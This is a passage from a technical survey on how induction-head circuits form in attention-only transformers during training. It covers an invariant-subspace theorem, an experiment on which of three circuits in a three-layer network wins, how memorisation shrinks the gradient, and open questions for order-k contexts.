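In the analyses above, the induction head can form in only one place. With more layers or heads, several copies of the circuit can form, and the network may also be able to memorise answers. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) extends the 19-dimensional result to these cases. It covers attention-only networks with any number of layers and heads, on tasks including in-context n-grams and multi-hop induction.

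The theorem assumes that swapping interchangeable tokens leaves the data distribution unchanged and that blocks of text have random position offsets. It also assumes that embeddings are perpendicular, that each head's query and key matrices are combined into one trainable matrix, and that the value maps are fixed so that each head writes to its own coordinates. Under these assumptions, weights that start in a certain small subspace stay in it when they are updated with the expected gradient. For two layers with one head each, this subspace has 28 dimensions. Nine of them come from a memorised pairing of tokens, which the earlier theorem left out.

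Musat and colleagues do not prove that weights starting outside this subspace move towards it, though the weights did in experiments. The theorem also does not determine which circuit will dominate within the subspace.

One experiment used a three-layer network with one head per layer, trained on an order-1 copying task. An induction circuit needs two heads in different layers, so any of the three pairs of heads could form one. The experiment varied the initial strength of two connections: the second layer's matching on the first layer's output, and the third layer's matching on the second layer's output.

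| Previous-token head | Matching head | Starting strengths that favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Both connections strong |
| Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Strong connection from layer 1 to layer 2 |
| Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Strong connection from layer 2 to layer 3 |

The circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefits when a connection it does not use starts out strong, and the circuit in layers 1 and 2 needs a strong start for one of its own connections and one used by a competing circuit. Only the last row fits the simplest rule, that a circuit wins if its own connections start out strong.

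The likely reason is that both circuits that start in layer 1 need the same previous-token head there, so training one helps the other, and the boundary between them is gradual. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 uses the same layers for different jobs, and its boundaries with the other two are sharp. A strong connection from layer 2 to layer 3 may help the circuit in layers 1 and 2 by holding back the one in layers 1 and 3. This explanation comes from an experiment on a two-dimensional slice of starting points and is supported by training curves from 12 random seeds.

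Competition with memorisation has a firmer theory. Suppose a fraction $f_r$ of queries use rare tokens that the network can't memorise, and that in a fraction $f_v$ of the remaining queries the answer differs from the usual one. Once the network has memorised the usual answers, the gradient for the induction head shrinks by the factor

$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\,f_v$$

up to errors that vanish for large vocabularies and confident memorisation. If both fractions are 0.1, the induction head keeps only 19 percent of its gradient. A further theorem shows that repeating the relevant pair b times in a long prompt multiplies the gradient by about b, which agrees with the argument about useful positions above.

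### Contexts longer than one token

None of these theorems shows that gradient descent learns an order-k count estimator for k ≥ 2 with one head per layer. In the closest convergence result, *Unveiling Induction Heads* (2024) proves that training a transformer with two attention layers and several heads on order-k chains produces a generalised induction head. A feedforward network selects which earlier tokens to compare, using a modified χ² mutual information that weighs how informative those tokens are against the complexity of the model.

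That proof also depends on staged training. Varre and colleagues describe it as having three stages, with initial weights that make different heads attend to different tokens from the start. These initial weights remove the difficulty that led Nichani and colleagues to leave the multi-head case open, which is that k identical heads all receive the same gradient, so something else has to make each one attend to a different parent. They also remove the plateaus at shorter contexts that ordinary training shows. *Unveiling Induction Heads* leaves open whether the result extends to a standard feedforward network and standard layer normalisation.

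*What One Cannot, Two Can* includes a perturbative analysis for chains of any order, but only for the version with two heads in the first layer. It leaves a full account of training on higher-order chains to future work. The invariant subspace of Musat and colleagues covers in-context n-grams, but it only restricts which weights training can reach.

With a single first-layer head, there is no symmetry between heads to break, but the head needs unequal attention weights to preserve the order of the last k tokens. The one-head construction uses weights that triple at each step into the past. When the rows of an order-k table are drawn independently from a uniform prior, the last k tokens all matter equally, so an information-based signal like the one in the order-1 proofs would tend to raise the attention to all of them about equally. No proof explains how gradient descent arrives at the increasing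 weights seen in trained networks for k = 3.
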